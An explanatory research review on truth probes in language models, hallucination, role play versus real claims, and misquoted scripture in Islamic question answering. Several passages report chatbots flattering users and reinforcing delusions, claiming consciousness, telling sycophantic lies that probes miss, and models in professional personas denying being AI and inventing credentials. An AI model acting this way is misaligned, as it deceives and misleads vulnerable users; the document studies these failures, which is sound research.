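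The model's vectors may well contain information about whether a statement is true. Ying and colleagues removed the directions that separated true from false across several kinds of statement, and still found directions that did so for a single kind but were close to chance on the rest. They conclude that a model has many truth directions, ranging from general to narrow, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them. This would explain why some researchers found a general truth direction while others found only narrow ones.

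The probes for the five kinds of statement failed on two kinds of lie, scoring only about 0.55. In the first kind, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise in the subject. In the second, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements broke the instruction. A probe trained on the second kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so the context of a conversation can reverse what a truth signal appears to mean. A single probe trained on all the data worked well on every kind of statement, which shows that there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed.

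Post-training made lies told to please users harder to detect. A probe trained on four of the kinds, leaving out ethics, scored 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the post-trained version.

The general direction also did little to make answers more accurate. Ying and colleagues shifted the vectors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Shifting them along a direction for a single kind of statement typically raised the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent, while shifting them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7 per cent. A signal that is useful for monitoring a model may therefore have little effect on the words the model produces.

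### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most probes must classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this makes the probes' results unreliable. They added a third class, "neither", for statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented. Their other statements were about real cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

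They criticise three assumptions behind earlier probes:

- Falsehood is the exact opposite of truth. This leaves no place for a statement that the model can neither support nor reject.
- The researchers' labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have learned anything about Bissau.
- The last token carries the signal. In "Boston is in the US.", the last token is the full stop, although the claim is complete before it.

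Their own method examines every token. It trains one classifier to separate true statements from everything else, a second for false statements and a third for "neither", and combines the results. It also estimates the uncertainty of each classification.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared methods on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They let the older true-or-false probes class a statement as "neither" when the evidence was unclear, but the probes still often confidently classed statements about invented places as true or false. The probes also transferred poorly to new subjects. When asked directly, the models tended to favour one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often.

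The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older probes, which were trained without any "neither" statements. An ordinary three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well as the new method when both were tested on that token, so much of the improvement probably came from adding the third class. The new method's clearer advantage was that it still worked on whole sentences and on new subjects.

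With the new method, the directions for truth and falsehood were largely separate. Their effective rank averaged 1.93, where opposite directions would give a value close to 1 and the maximum is 2. A model can therefore lack evidence for a claim without representing it as false, and sensible abstention requires that distinction.

Ying and colleagues' probes succeeded on a much larger model and a test without invented names, so the results here don't contradict that success. But the results limit what it means, because a probe can separate known facts from known falsehoods almost perfectly and still give a confident answer about Staakess.

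### Familiar fiction and new inventions

The "neither" class contained only newly invented statements. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added well-known fiction, including "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They asked how much a model's acceptance of real facts changes when someone treats such statements as true, and whether the effect is larger for inventions absent from the model's training data.

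They measured the effect by counting retractions, which are true statements that a model accepts before the change but not after it. If a model accepts 200 true statements about cities and then stops accepting 54 of them, its retraction rate is 54/200, or 0.27.

In one version of the experiment, Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt before a real one. The model had to label the real statement true, false or neither. Some of the invented statements contained names spelled like real ones, and others contained names spelled like fictional ones. The table gives the median retraction rates across 21 models for two of the three subjects.

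| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fiction, correct and incorrect | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Well-known fiction, correct only | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| New inventions spelled like real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| New inventions spelled like fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Familiar fictional places disturbed the models' judgements of real cities about half as much as newly invented ones did. The difference was smaller for the third subject, medicines. Spelling cannot explain the pattern in cities, because names that imitated the fictional ones had nearly twice their effect. Models may have learned from other texts that Bikini Bottom belongs to a cartoon, so a list of such places would do little to change their judgement of where Surat is.

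The models may have retracted their answers without losing track of the facts. An answer of "neither" counted as a retraction, and a model given 100 statements about nonexistent places might reasonably assume the next one was also invented. Ravfogel's explanation also predicts that a model will lower its confidence in correct answers after a run of false ones. Either way, the models were reacting to the prompt, and Dies and colleagues did not test whether the models would accept the same facts again in a new conversation.

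In the second version of the experiment, Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, then measured the share of real facts it stopped classifying as true. That share stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word meanings.

In the second version of the experiment, the models received no misleading prompt, so their vectors stayed the same and only the probe's labels changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models' internal representations stayed stable while their answers changed. The low rates show that a probe can class Bikini Bottom as true with little change in how it classifies real cities. A direct comparison would apply the original probe to the model's vectors after the model had processed the 100 misleading statements.

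The true statements that models retracted were often ambiguous or obscure. They included "Lima is in the United States", which is true of the town in Ohio, and statements about rare words such as "nard". The models probably had the weakest support for these claims to begin with.

### Recalling something and being right

Familiarity can also make a false statement look true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that internal signals mostly show whether a model is recalling stored information about a subject, and much less whether its output is correct.

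Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model can use this association to write correctly that Obama taught law in Chicago, or wrongly that he was born there. They call the wrong claim an associated hallucination. A model asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born has hardly anything stored about her. If it answers "Portland", they call this an unassociated hallucination.

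They sorted a model's errors into these two groups by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the model writes its answer. If blocking it changed the model's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as associated. Of 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

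They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The first three detectors in the table used the model's internal activity. The last two used only the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. All the figures are AUROCs for Llama 3 8B.

| What the detector used | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
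| Vector for the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector for the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 is useful, but one with 0.69 would miss many errors or raise many false alarms. But 0.69 is well above chance, so the last token's vector contained some information about correctness even in the hard cases. The values of 0.48 and 0.49 came from methods that did not use the model's internal activity, so they are not evidence that the information was absent there.

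Cheang and colleagues selected errors in which the subject's name strongly affected the answer, so these errors were bound to resemble correct answers in some ways. They acknowledge that this applies to the flow of information they had blocked, and point out that other measurements show the same similarity. For example, the vectors for the subjects' names were about as long in associated hallucinations as in correct answers, but shorter in unassociated ones.

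Associated hallucinations made up about 16 per cent of all errors, but they were more common for famous subjects. Among the subjects with the most popular Wikipedia pages, 14 per cent of answers were associated hallucinations and 34 per cent were unassociated ones. Users often ask about famous people, so they may see associated hallucinations, which are harder to detect, more often than the overall figure suggests.

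Training the model to abstain was also harder for associated hallucinations. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama declined to answer in 82 per cent of new cases of that kind, though it also declined 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated hallucinations, it declined in only 33 per cent of new cases.

These findings fit Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's warning about labels. If a model has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, its internal activity should resemble that of a model stating a fact, just as probes usually classified false claims as true after Slocum and colleagues implanted them. A probe would then correctly detect what the model had learned, even though it was false. The experiment doesn't show how many errors were of this kind, or how many the model could have corrected if asked differently.

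### Recognising familiar names

A model could abstain from questions like the one about Brenda Johnston if it had an internal signal for names it has nothing stored about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each vector down into a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something recognisable.

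One feature was active mainly on names the model had information about, such as Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active mainly on names it had no information about, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both features responded to names of films, songs, cities and basketball players.

When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model declined almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss.

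*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to Anthropic, which developed the model, Claude declines to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppress that default. On this account, a hallucination is most likely when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the particular fact.

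Models differ in how reliably they decline to answer when they don't recognize a name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a group of models with questions about people. Some often declined when the name was little known, while others always wrote a confident biography.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) question whether the features found in Gemma normally control its answers. They repeated the original experiment with the 2-billion-parameter model and confirmed that strengthening the "unknown" feature raised abstention, from 33 to 79 per cent of questions about unknown names. But this pushed the feature far beyond any value it had on ordinary text. When they set it to a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance.

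The researchers also tested the features by changing the name a prompt used for an item. The model answered more questions correctly about items such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* when the prompt used the common name instead of a rare alias such as "BFP4F", with an average difference of 11.2 percentage points. Copying the entire vector from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the value of the feature labelled "known" recovered none. So the vector contained what the model needed to answer correctly, but the "known" feature alone was not enough to supply it.

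The same doubt applies to truth directions. Ying and colleagues, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, added an artificial shift to a model's vectors to test whether these directions affect its output, but a model may respond to such a shift without normally using the direction. A better test of whether a model uses its truth signal when it writes would be to copy natural values between matched true and false statements, as Che and Li did with names.

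## Stories, role play and real claims in one conversation

A user may ask a chatbot for a story, role-play with it and then ask it a real question in one conversation. Most experiments with probes tested statements one at a time, so they reveal little about such cases. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that the text before a statement can change how a probe classifies it, even when that text has no bearing on whether the statement is true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, a Google DeepMind study, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's truth signal through whole conversations. Role play reversed the signal on the subject under discussion, while stories changed it much less.

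### The opposite-day test

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" right as often as "no", so a probe could not succeed by detecting either word. Some questions were general, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation.

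They gave Gemma each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe on the general questions to find a "factuality" direction. To follow the signal along this direction through a conversation, the researchers computed a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, right answer) − φ(q_i, wrong answer)]

Suppose the probe scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −1 on the question about sound, which adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, the question adds −2. A negative total means the probe now tends to rate wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

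The first version of the probe failed when the researchers gave Gemma a short scripted exchange with instructions to give the opposite of every real answer because it was opposite day. The exchange included two examples, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The margin turned negative. The direction may have tracked the answer Gemma was supposed to give rather than factuality. These usually match because post-training rewards factual answers, but they conflict on opposite day. The researchers therefore retrained the probe on general questions from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, so that a direction tracking the expected answer would fail on the opposite-day half. They used the retrained probe in later experiments.

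### After role play

The main experiments used two scripts. One was part of a published conversation about whether a chatbot was conscious. In the other, the chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian religious traditions regard as centres of energy in the body, and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had written neither script, but the researchers presented the chatbot's lines as its own earlier replies. They then asked it questions, with these results:

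| Questions about | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness script | After the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Gemma scored 0 on the chakras questions, where guessing would give about 50 per cent, so it was consistently giving the wrong answer rather than guessing, presumably because its character would give that answer. The internal signal changed in the same way, with the margin becoming negative for questions on each script's topic but staying positive for general facts. The probe therefore still worked on sound in a vacuum while it was misjudging chakras.

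The signal also reversed when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could, so the reversal did not depend on using someone else's script. A probe that correctly identifies false statements at the start of a conversation may therefore give the opposite result later on.

Larger models shifted more. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed in a similar way but somewhat less, and the 4-billion version changed little, perhaps because it was worse at following a long conversation. The finding rests on a few conversations and one family of models. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly with no context, so there was no reliable signal to follow through the longer scripts. The chakras script gives clearer evidence than the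 consciousness questions, since philosophers dispute the right answers to those.

### After stories

Lampinen and colleagues also tested two science-fiction stories. In each case, the user asked for a story, a reply attributed to the model told it, and questions about its subject followed. A story about a civilisation hidden inside the sun barely changed the signal. A story about a language model that became conscious, with the same name as the model under test, changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the role play did.

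This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a model can keep fact and fiction apart within a conversation. Gemma separated fact from explicit fiction much better than from unmarked pretence. The stories and the role play both contained untrue claims, but only the stories came with a request that identified them as fiction. Nothing in the chakras script indicated that the chatbot was pretending, and a person reading it without an introduction might not have realised it either.

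The label may not be the whole explanation, however. In the role play, the chatbot made the claims in its own voice, so a truthful answer would have contradicted what it had just said, whereas in the stories a narrator made the claims. The subjects also differed, since none of the stories was about chakras. A stricter test would present the same claims in both forms and vary only whether the user called them fiction.

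The end of a story is also easier to recognize than the end of a role play. A question that follows a finished story is probably a real one, but a question in the middle of a role play may still be part of it. If a user spends ten minutes talking to a model playing a god and then asks about chakras, the user may want an answer in character.

An explicit label can even keep a model in character. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models how they had acquired their expertise. The models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8 per cent of replies when they had no assigned profession, but in only 36.2 per cent when the prompt told them they were a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a musician or a business owner. Some described medical training they had never had.

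In a separate run with the neurosurgeon, changing "You are" to "You are roleplaying as" lowered the rate from 22.7 to 12.4 per cent. The new wording made it clearer that the model was meant to play a part, but not that the question about training was outside the role play. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate to 66.6 per cent. Labelling the role play seems to help most when the model can also tell whether the next question is part of it.

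### A role or a change of belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the signal follows the role a model is playing, as coauthor Murray Shanahan's account of chatbots would suggest. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one insisting that they were conscious and the other denying it. The signal switched back and forth with the speaker, which would be very odd for a belief.

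In another test, the researchers added a final exchange to the chakras script, in which the user asked for a review of the conversation and the chatbot criticised its own replies. The signal moved partway back towards the facts. It also unexpectedly weakened on general questions, though accuracy on those questions stayed at 94.8 per cent.

The rival description is that the model's beliefs change. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's beliefs by what it says and does. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions. It also changed many of its choices of action, which makes the shift harder to dismiss as mere talk. By this definition, Gemma's beliefs about chakras changed too. But changing position in a moral debate may be a reasonable response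 to an argument, and the study did not examine the models' internal activity.

The two descriptions differ on whether the model still represents its usual answer while it plays a role. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They placed true and false answers after the same character instructions and checked whether eight existing probes could tell them apart. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC was 0.44 in this test, down from 0.86 when the true answers followed ordinary assistant instructions.

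Many of the probes turned out to be tracking whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly all the probes tended to favour the wrong answers.

The researchers then trained a new probe partly on examples in which the model was told to answer falsely. It scored 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues had used. Information about the assistant's usual answer was therefore still present during the role play, which supports the role-play reading. But these were single exchanges, and the opposite-day probe, which was also trained on reversed answers, had failed after a long conversation. The new probe also did worst with fictional characters, such as a wizard from Harry Potter.

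Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that the answer depends on how a model comes to play its part. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, whose contemporaries believed that an invisible aether carried light. Instructions in a prompt changed what the models said but had little effect on the truth signal. Light training on 300 answers in character had a similar result. In Llama 3.3 70B, this training raised the score of the era's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

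When the researchers replied that many experts disagreed, the lightly trained model stood by those false beliefs 14 per cent of the time. It often backed down without leaving character. For true statements that the character would also have accepted, the rate was 65 per cent. More intensive character training raised the rate for false beliefs to 62 per cent and moved the truth signal further, by 0.12. Such training changes the model itself, so the result can reasonably be described as closer to belief. A conversation does not change the model's internal numbers, and a new chat without the old text starts afresh.

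### Story details in factual answers

Even clearly labelled fiction can affect a model's factual answers when it has no other information. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of different sources. In one piece of fan fiction, a mother waiting for help with her son's care remembers reading that an institute has an annual budget of $9.5 billion. In the prompt, the researchers gave the models each document's web address, told them to ignore untrustworthy sources and asked them to say "I don't know" if they had nothing reliable.

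| Model | Answered when fan fiction was the only relevant source | Failed to give the encyclopedia's answer when fan fiction contradicted it | Included the story's detail in a factual summary, with an encyclopedia article also available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When asked, the models could identify which sources were more reliable, but they often did not apply that judgment. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, but then mentioned in its summary a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story.

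These results seem to conflict with Gemma's steadiness after the story about the sun because the two tests asked for different things. Gemma had learned a great deal that rules out a civilisation inside the sun, but nothing the models had learned contradicted an invented budget. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern in training, where warnings protected models much better against absurd claims than against plausible ones. A story set in the real world may also contain accurate background, so its budget figure is some evidence. But the models were wrong to give it as the answer, because the prompt had told them not to. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

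Models can also misapply an invented premise. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested GPT-4o and other models on questions that combined stored facts with a hypothetical premise. The models sometimes ignored the premise and sometimes followed it blindly. *Concept Incongruence* reports that models playing characters who had died still answered questions about events after their deaths, and answered less accurately than when they were playing no role.

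### From role play to sincere claims

In real conversations, users sometimes come to believe that a chatbot's performance describes the real world. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who repeatedly role-played with a chatbot and asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its character. The user pasted the message into one conversation after another and kept revising it. Eventually the role play turned into claims about how the software worked. The chatbot said that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

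A conversation can go the same way without starting from a story. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a test in which a user kept pressing Qwen 3 32B about AI consciousness and rejecting its cautious replies. The model's internal activity moved away from the pattern typical of its assistant role. When the user said family members were worried, the model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." After the researchers limited how far the activity could move, the model gave more measured answers to the same user. This suggests that the movement contributed to the false reassurance.

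Some newer assistants may resist this better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) quotes auditors who held test conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. One noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". Another found that GPT-5 calmed the user's more delusional impulses and made no such claim. But the notes describe individual conversations of different kinds, so they don't fairly compare the two models. GPT-5 also had lapses. One auditor saw it redirect a user and reinforce the user's delusion in the same sentence.

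## Invented and misattributed quotations in religious writing

A chatbot that drafts a sermon may retell a parable, quote a verse and state a doctrine in a single paragraph, and a reader has to check each differently. Misquotation matters more in religious writing than in most other writing, because believers may treat the exact words of a scripture as binding. Most tests that measure errors concern Islam. Error rates in these tests range from 0 to nearly 100 per cent, largely because researchers tested different models, set them different tasks and counted different things as errors.

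### Text, teaching and truth

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Muhammad led a funeral prayer for a king who had died abroad, so Muslims should pray for the absent dead." A reader could ask whether a text reports the prayer, whether Islam teaches the conclusion, and whether any of it is true.

The story about the Najashi, the king of Abyssinia, comes from the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Anyone with the cited collection can check the quotation. If the chatbot misquoted the report or gave it the wrong number, a believer and an atheist could agree on the mistake.

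The correct answer depends on the school of law. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) includes this case in a test of Islamic rulings. Abu Hanifa and Malik, whose followers formed two of the four main Sunni schools, held that Islamic law does not prescribe the prayer, because the king's case was a special privilege of the Prophet. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founding figures of the other two, held that it does, and that anyone who calls it a privilege needs evidence. The chatbot's conclusion is right for only two of the four schools. Adding "According to the Shafi'i school" would correct it, much as Lewis's prefix "In the Holmes stories" corrects statements about Holmes, though without implying that anything is invented.

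Calling the sentence true could mean that the prayer took place, which is a question for historians, or that God wants Muslims to pray this way, which researchers can't settle with an answer key. When researchers call a religious answer "factual", they usually mean that it agrees with a text or with the recorded teaching of a school of thought.

### Why scripture invites misquotation

Well-known scripture exists in many versions. In Exodus 20:2, God brings Israel out of "the land of slavery" in the New International Version and "the house of slavery" in the English Standard Version. A model trained on both will give "land" and "house" some probability. If it starts in one translation and switches to the other partway through, the quotation will match neither, even though each phrase appears in a real Bible. Sermons and devotional books add paraphrases, often with the reference attached, so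 a single verse number may appear beside dozens of wordings.

Scripture's style is also easy to imitate, so an invented verse can sound right. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) cites a study of inheritance law in which some models, mostly open ones, made up Qur'anic verses to justify their answers.

Verse numbers have no comparable pattern. John 3:16 appears on countless web pages, but an obscure verse may appear beside its number on very few, so its reference is like the birthdays that a model sees only once in training. A model might then quote the verse correctly but give a nearby number.

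### Matching a verse to its reference

In *Visual Sanad*, Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud (2026) tested how well models detect wrong references to the Qur'an. They paired each of 100 verses in English translation with its correct reference and three wrong ones. They showed every pair to 12 models as an image in six designs and asked whether the verse and reference matched. Some designs included decoration or a heading such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation". The table gives the share of wrong references that five of the models accepted.

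| Model | All wrong references | Nearby verse, same chapter | Distant verse, same chapter | Similar wording, another chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.7% | 10.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.9% | 20.2% | 3.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.4% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 78.8% |

GPT-4o seems to have been able to roughly identify where each verse belonged. It rarely accepted a reference to a distant verse in the same chapter, but it more often accepted a reference to a nearby verse or one with similar wording. GPT-5.5 accepted none of the 1,800 images with a wrong reference and rejected only one of the 600 with a correct one, so at least one recent model can do this task almost perfectly.

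The eight open-weight models accepted between 52 and 99 per cent of the wrong references. Most of them accepted nearly every reference, whether correct or wrong. MiniCPM-V 4.5, for example, accepted 99.2 per cent of the wrong references and 99.7 per cent of the correct ones. The models almost always copied the displayed reference correctly, so misreading was not the reason. They also almost never abstained.

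The official-looking headings had mixed effects. They raised the share of wrong references that InternVL3.5-38B accepted from 69 to 89 per cent, but the Islamic heading lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's share from 51 to 34 per cent. When Abtahi and colleagues told the models to ignore decoration and headings, Qwen3-VL-32B got no better at telling wrong references from correct ones. It accepted fewer wrong references (43 per cent, down from 52) but rejected more correct ones (46 per cent, up from 36).

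Every verse in the test was genuine, so the results cover misattributed verses but not invented ones. The test also measured only how well models judge references, and earlier experiments on judging and writing suggest that a model that spots a wrong reference might still write one in a sermon.

### Exact conditions and broad principles

Islamic law requires more exact recall. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open ones. Its 718 questions came from 38 legal works, written over some 1,200 years by authors from seven schools. The prompt typically identified the book, author and page but did not include the passage. OpenAI's o3 marked the answers against an expert's reference answers, and on a sample its marks agreed well with those of two Islamic law experts.

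The questions fall into 13 tasks, and the hallucination rates varied greatly between them. These are the rates for four tasks when the prompt included worked examples:

| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Range across nine models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the conditions for a contract or ruling | 34 | 35% | 35–76% | 58% |
| Explain how two rules differ | 21 | 29% | 24–76% | 47% |
| Say whether an author cites another jurist, and whom | 83 | 41% | 24–64% | 49% |
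| Connect a ruling to a general legal maxim | 17 | 6% | 0–35% | 10% |

Elmahjub and colleagues describe the averages for listing conditions and comparing rules as 50 to 70 per cent, slightly higher than the second figure supports. They attribute the pattern to the kind of knowledge each task needs. A model can use general knowledge to explain why a legal code puts the intention of a contract above its form, but not to work out how many conditions one medieval jurist set for one type of sale.

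One question concerned the *salam* sale, in which a buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. Abu Hanifa required the contract to state six things, but the question specified "exactly 8 conditions". Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, including some that the source does not contain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 4 of the 51 false premises in the benchmark, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44.

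The low hallucination rate for maxims leaves out some wrong answers. GPT-5 answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, one partly correctly and four wrongly, but only one answer was counted as a hallucination. By the benchmark's rule, all four wrong answers should have counted. Seventeen questions are also too few for a precise rate.

Results for single tasks are more informative than the overall scores. GPT-5's published score of 67.65 per cent is a plain average of the 13 tasks, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. GPT-5 answered about 77 per cent of all the questions correctly, but that figure includes the 267 questions, which asked only whether a given book discusses a given topic. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 98 per cent on those, perhaps because the answer was nearly always yes.

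Abstention also explains part of the difference between models. When asked which jurists an author cites, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 27 per cent of the questions and hallucinated on 24 per cent. GPT-5 declined 1 per cent and hallucinated on 41 per cent. GPT-5 also gave more correct answers, 47 per cent compared with 35, so it would have ranked higher on a test that counted only correct answers.

### Missing citations and false ones

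A study of ordinary use found milder problems. For *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) asked participants in Australia and the United Kingdom to put everyday questions to chatbots of their choice, then examined answers from six systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The most common problem was a citation too vague to check. A chatbot would attribute a saying to "Sahih al-Bukhari", a collection of thousands of hadith, without giving a number, or write "scholars have said" without naming any. The paper describes missing hadith citations as "common" and possible invented citations as "rare".

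The two studies are compatible because they gave the models different amounts of freedom, and a model has far more opportunity to go wrong when it can't choose what to quote. A request such as "Provide a Hadith about intentions and explain it" lets the chatbot choose, and the most famous hadith on the subject, "Actions are judged by intentions", is an easy choice. A question from IslamicLegalBench has one correct answer, often from a book that the researchers chose partly because it is little discussed online.

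They also counted different things. IslamicLegalBench counts a wrong answer as a hallucination even if the model invented no source, and a partly correct answer as one if it contains an invented detail. On the questions about conditions, GPT-5 had 12 hallucinations but only six wholly wrong answers, so at least half of the hallucinations were partly correct answers. A missing hadith number isn't a false statement, so it is not itself a hallucination, but it can hide one because the reader has no practical way to look up the saying.

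Akbar and colleagues' description of invented sources as "rare" is weak evidence about how often chatbots invent them. They based their conclusions on five sets of five questions and published no counts. The category they called "rare" also included references that looked authentic but that a reader could not trace, which might be real or invented.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts that this study lacks, though only for one model. Fanar, an Arabic model with 9 billion parameters, answered 4,000 questions on Islam, history, science and geography, and experts marked every false or unsupported passage. Of the 1,000 answers about Islam, 49.7 per cent contained at least one error, compared with 35.3 per cent for history. An answer counted as a hallucination even if its main point was right and only the supporting verse was wrong.

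About 61 per cent of the faulty passages in the answers about Islam had wrong or missing support, such as a mistaken reference or a statement attributed to the wrong source, whereas 93 per cent of those in the science answers contradicted the facts. For example, when asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places where the reader should prostrate, the language model Fanar correctly named chapter 22 but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. A test that checked only the chapter would have given the answer full credit.

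### Declining to answer and catching errors

Atif and colleagues tested six language models on 120 questions about Islamic worship and family life, each in Arabic and English and with a separate answer for each of the four Sunni schools of law. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, gave fully correct answers to 46 per cent of the English questions and 28 per cent of the Arabic ones, even though the source was an Arabic encyclopedia. In English, it did best on the Hanafi school, at 56 per cent, and worst on the Maliki school, at 37 per cent. The researchers suspect this is because the web contains more Hanafi material.

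They then told the three best models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". How often the models abstained still varied, even for the same model in different languages. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained on 90 per cent of the questions, answered about 9 per cent correctly and got 1 per cent wrong. In English, it abstained on only about 20 per cent and got about 40 per cent wrong. GPT-4o never abstained in English and was wrong about 45 per cent of the time.

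Whether Gemini's caution in Arabic was worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong ruling could do. With no penalty for errors, it would score about 9 points per 100 questions in Arabic and 45 in English. With a penalty of 3 points per error, which Kalai and colleagues derive for a confidence threshold of 75 per cent, it would score about 6 in Arabic and −75 in English. A user might reasonably prefer the caution Gemini showed in Arabic if a mistake could invalidate a fast or a marriage. But this part of the study used only 48 questions in each language, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

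A separate program can also check a model's answers for errors. Ziani trained Google's Gemma 4 12B to do this, partly with genuine quotations from the Qur'an and hadith in which he had changed, removed or added words. On 600 of Fanar's answers about Islam, the detector correctly decided whether there was an error 93.5 per cent of the time and picked the right answer from six options 89.5 per cent of the time. Its training data also included 600 items from an earlier release of the same benchmark, so the scores would be inflated if any of them reappeared in the test.

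About half of Fanar's answers on Islam contained errors, but when researchers asked it to judge those answers, it was right about 91 per cent of the time. As in the snowballing experiments, the model could often recognise afterwards that something it had written was false.

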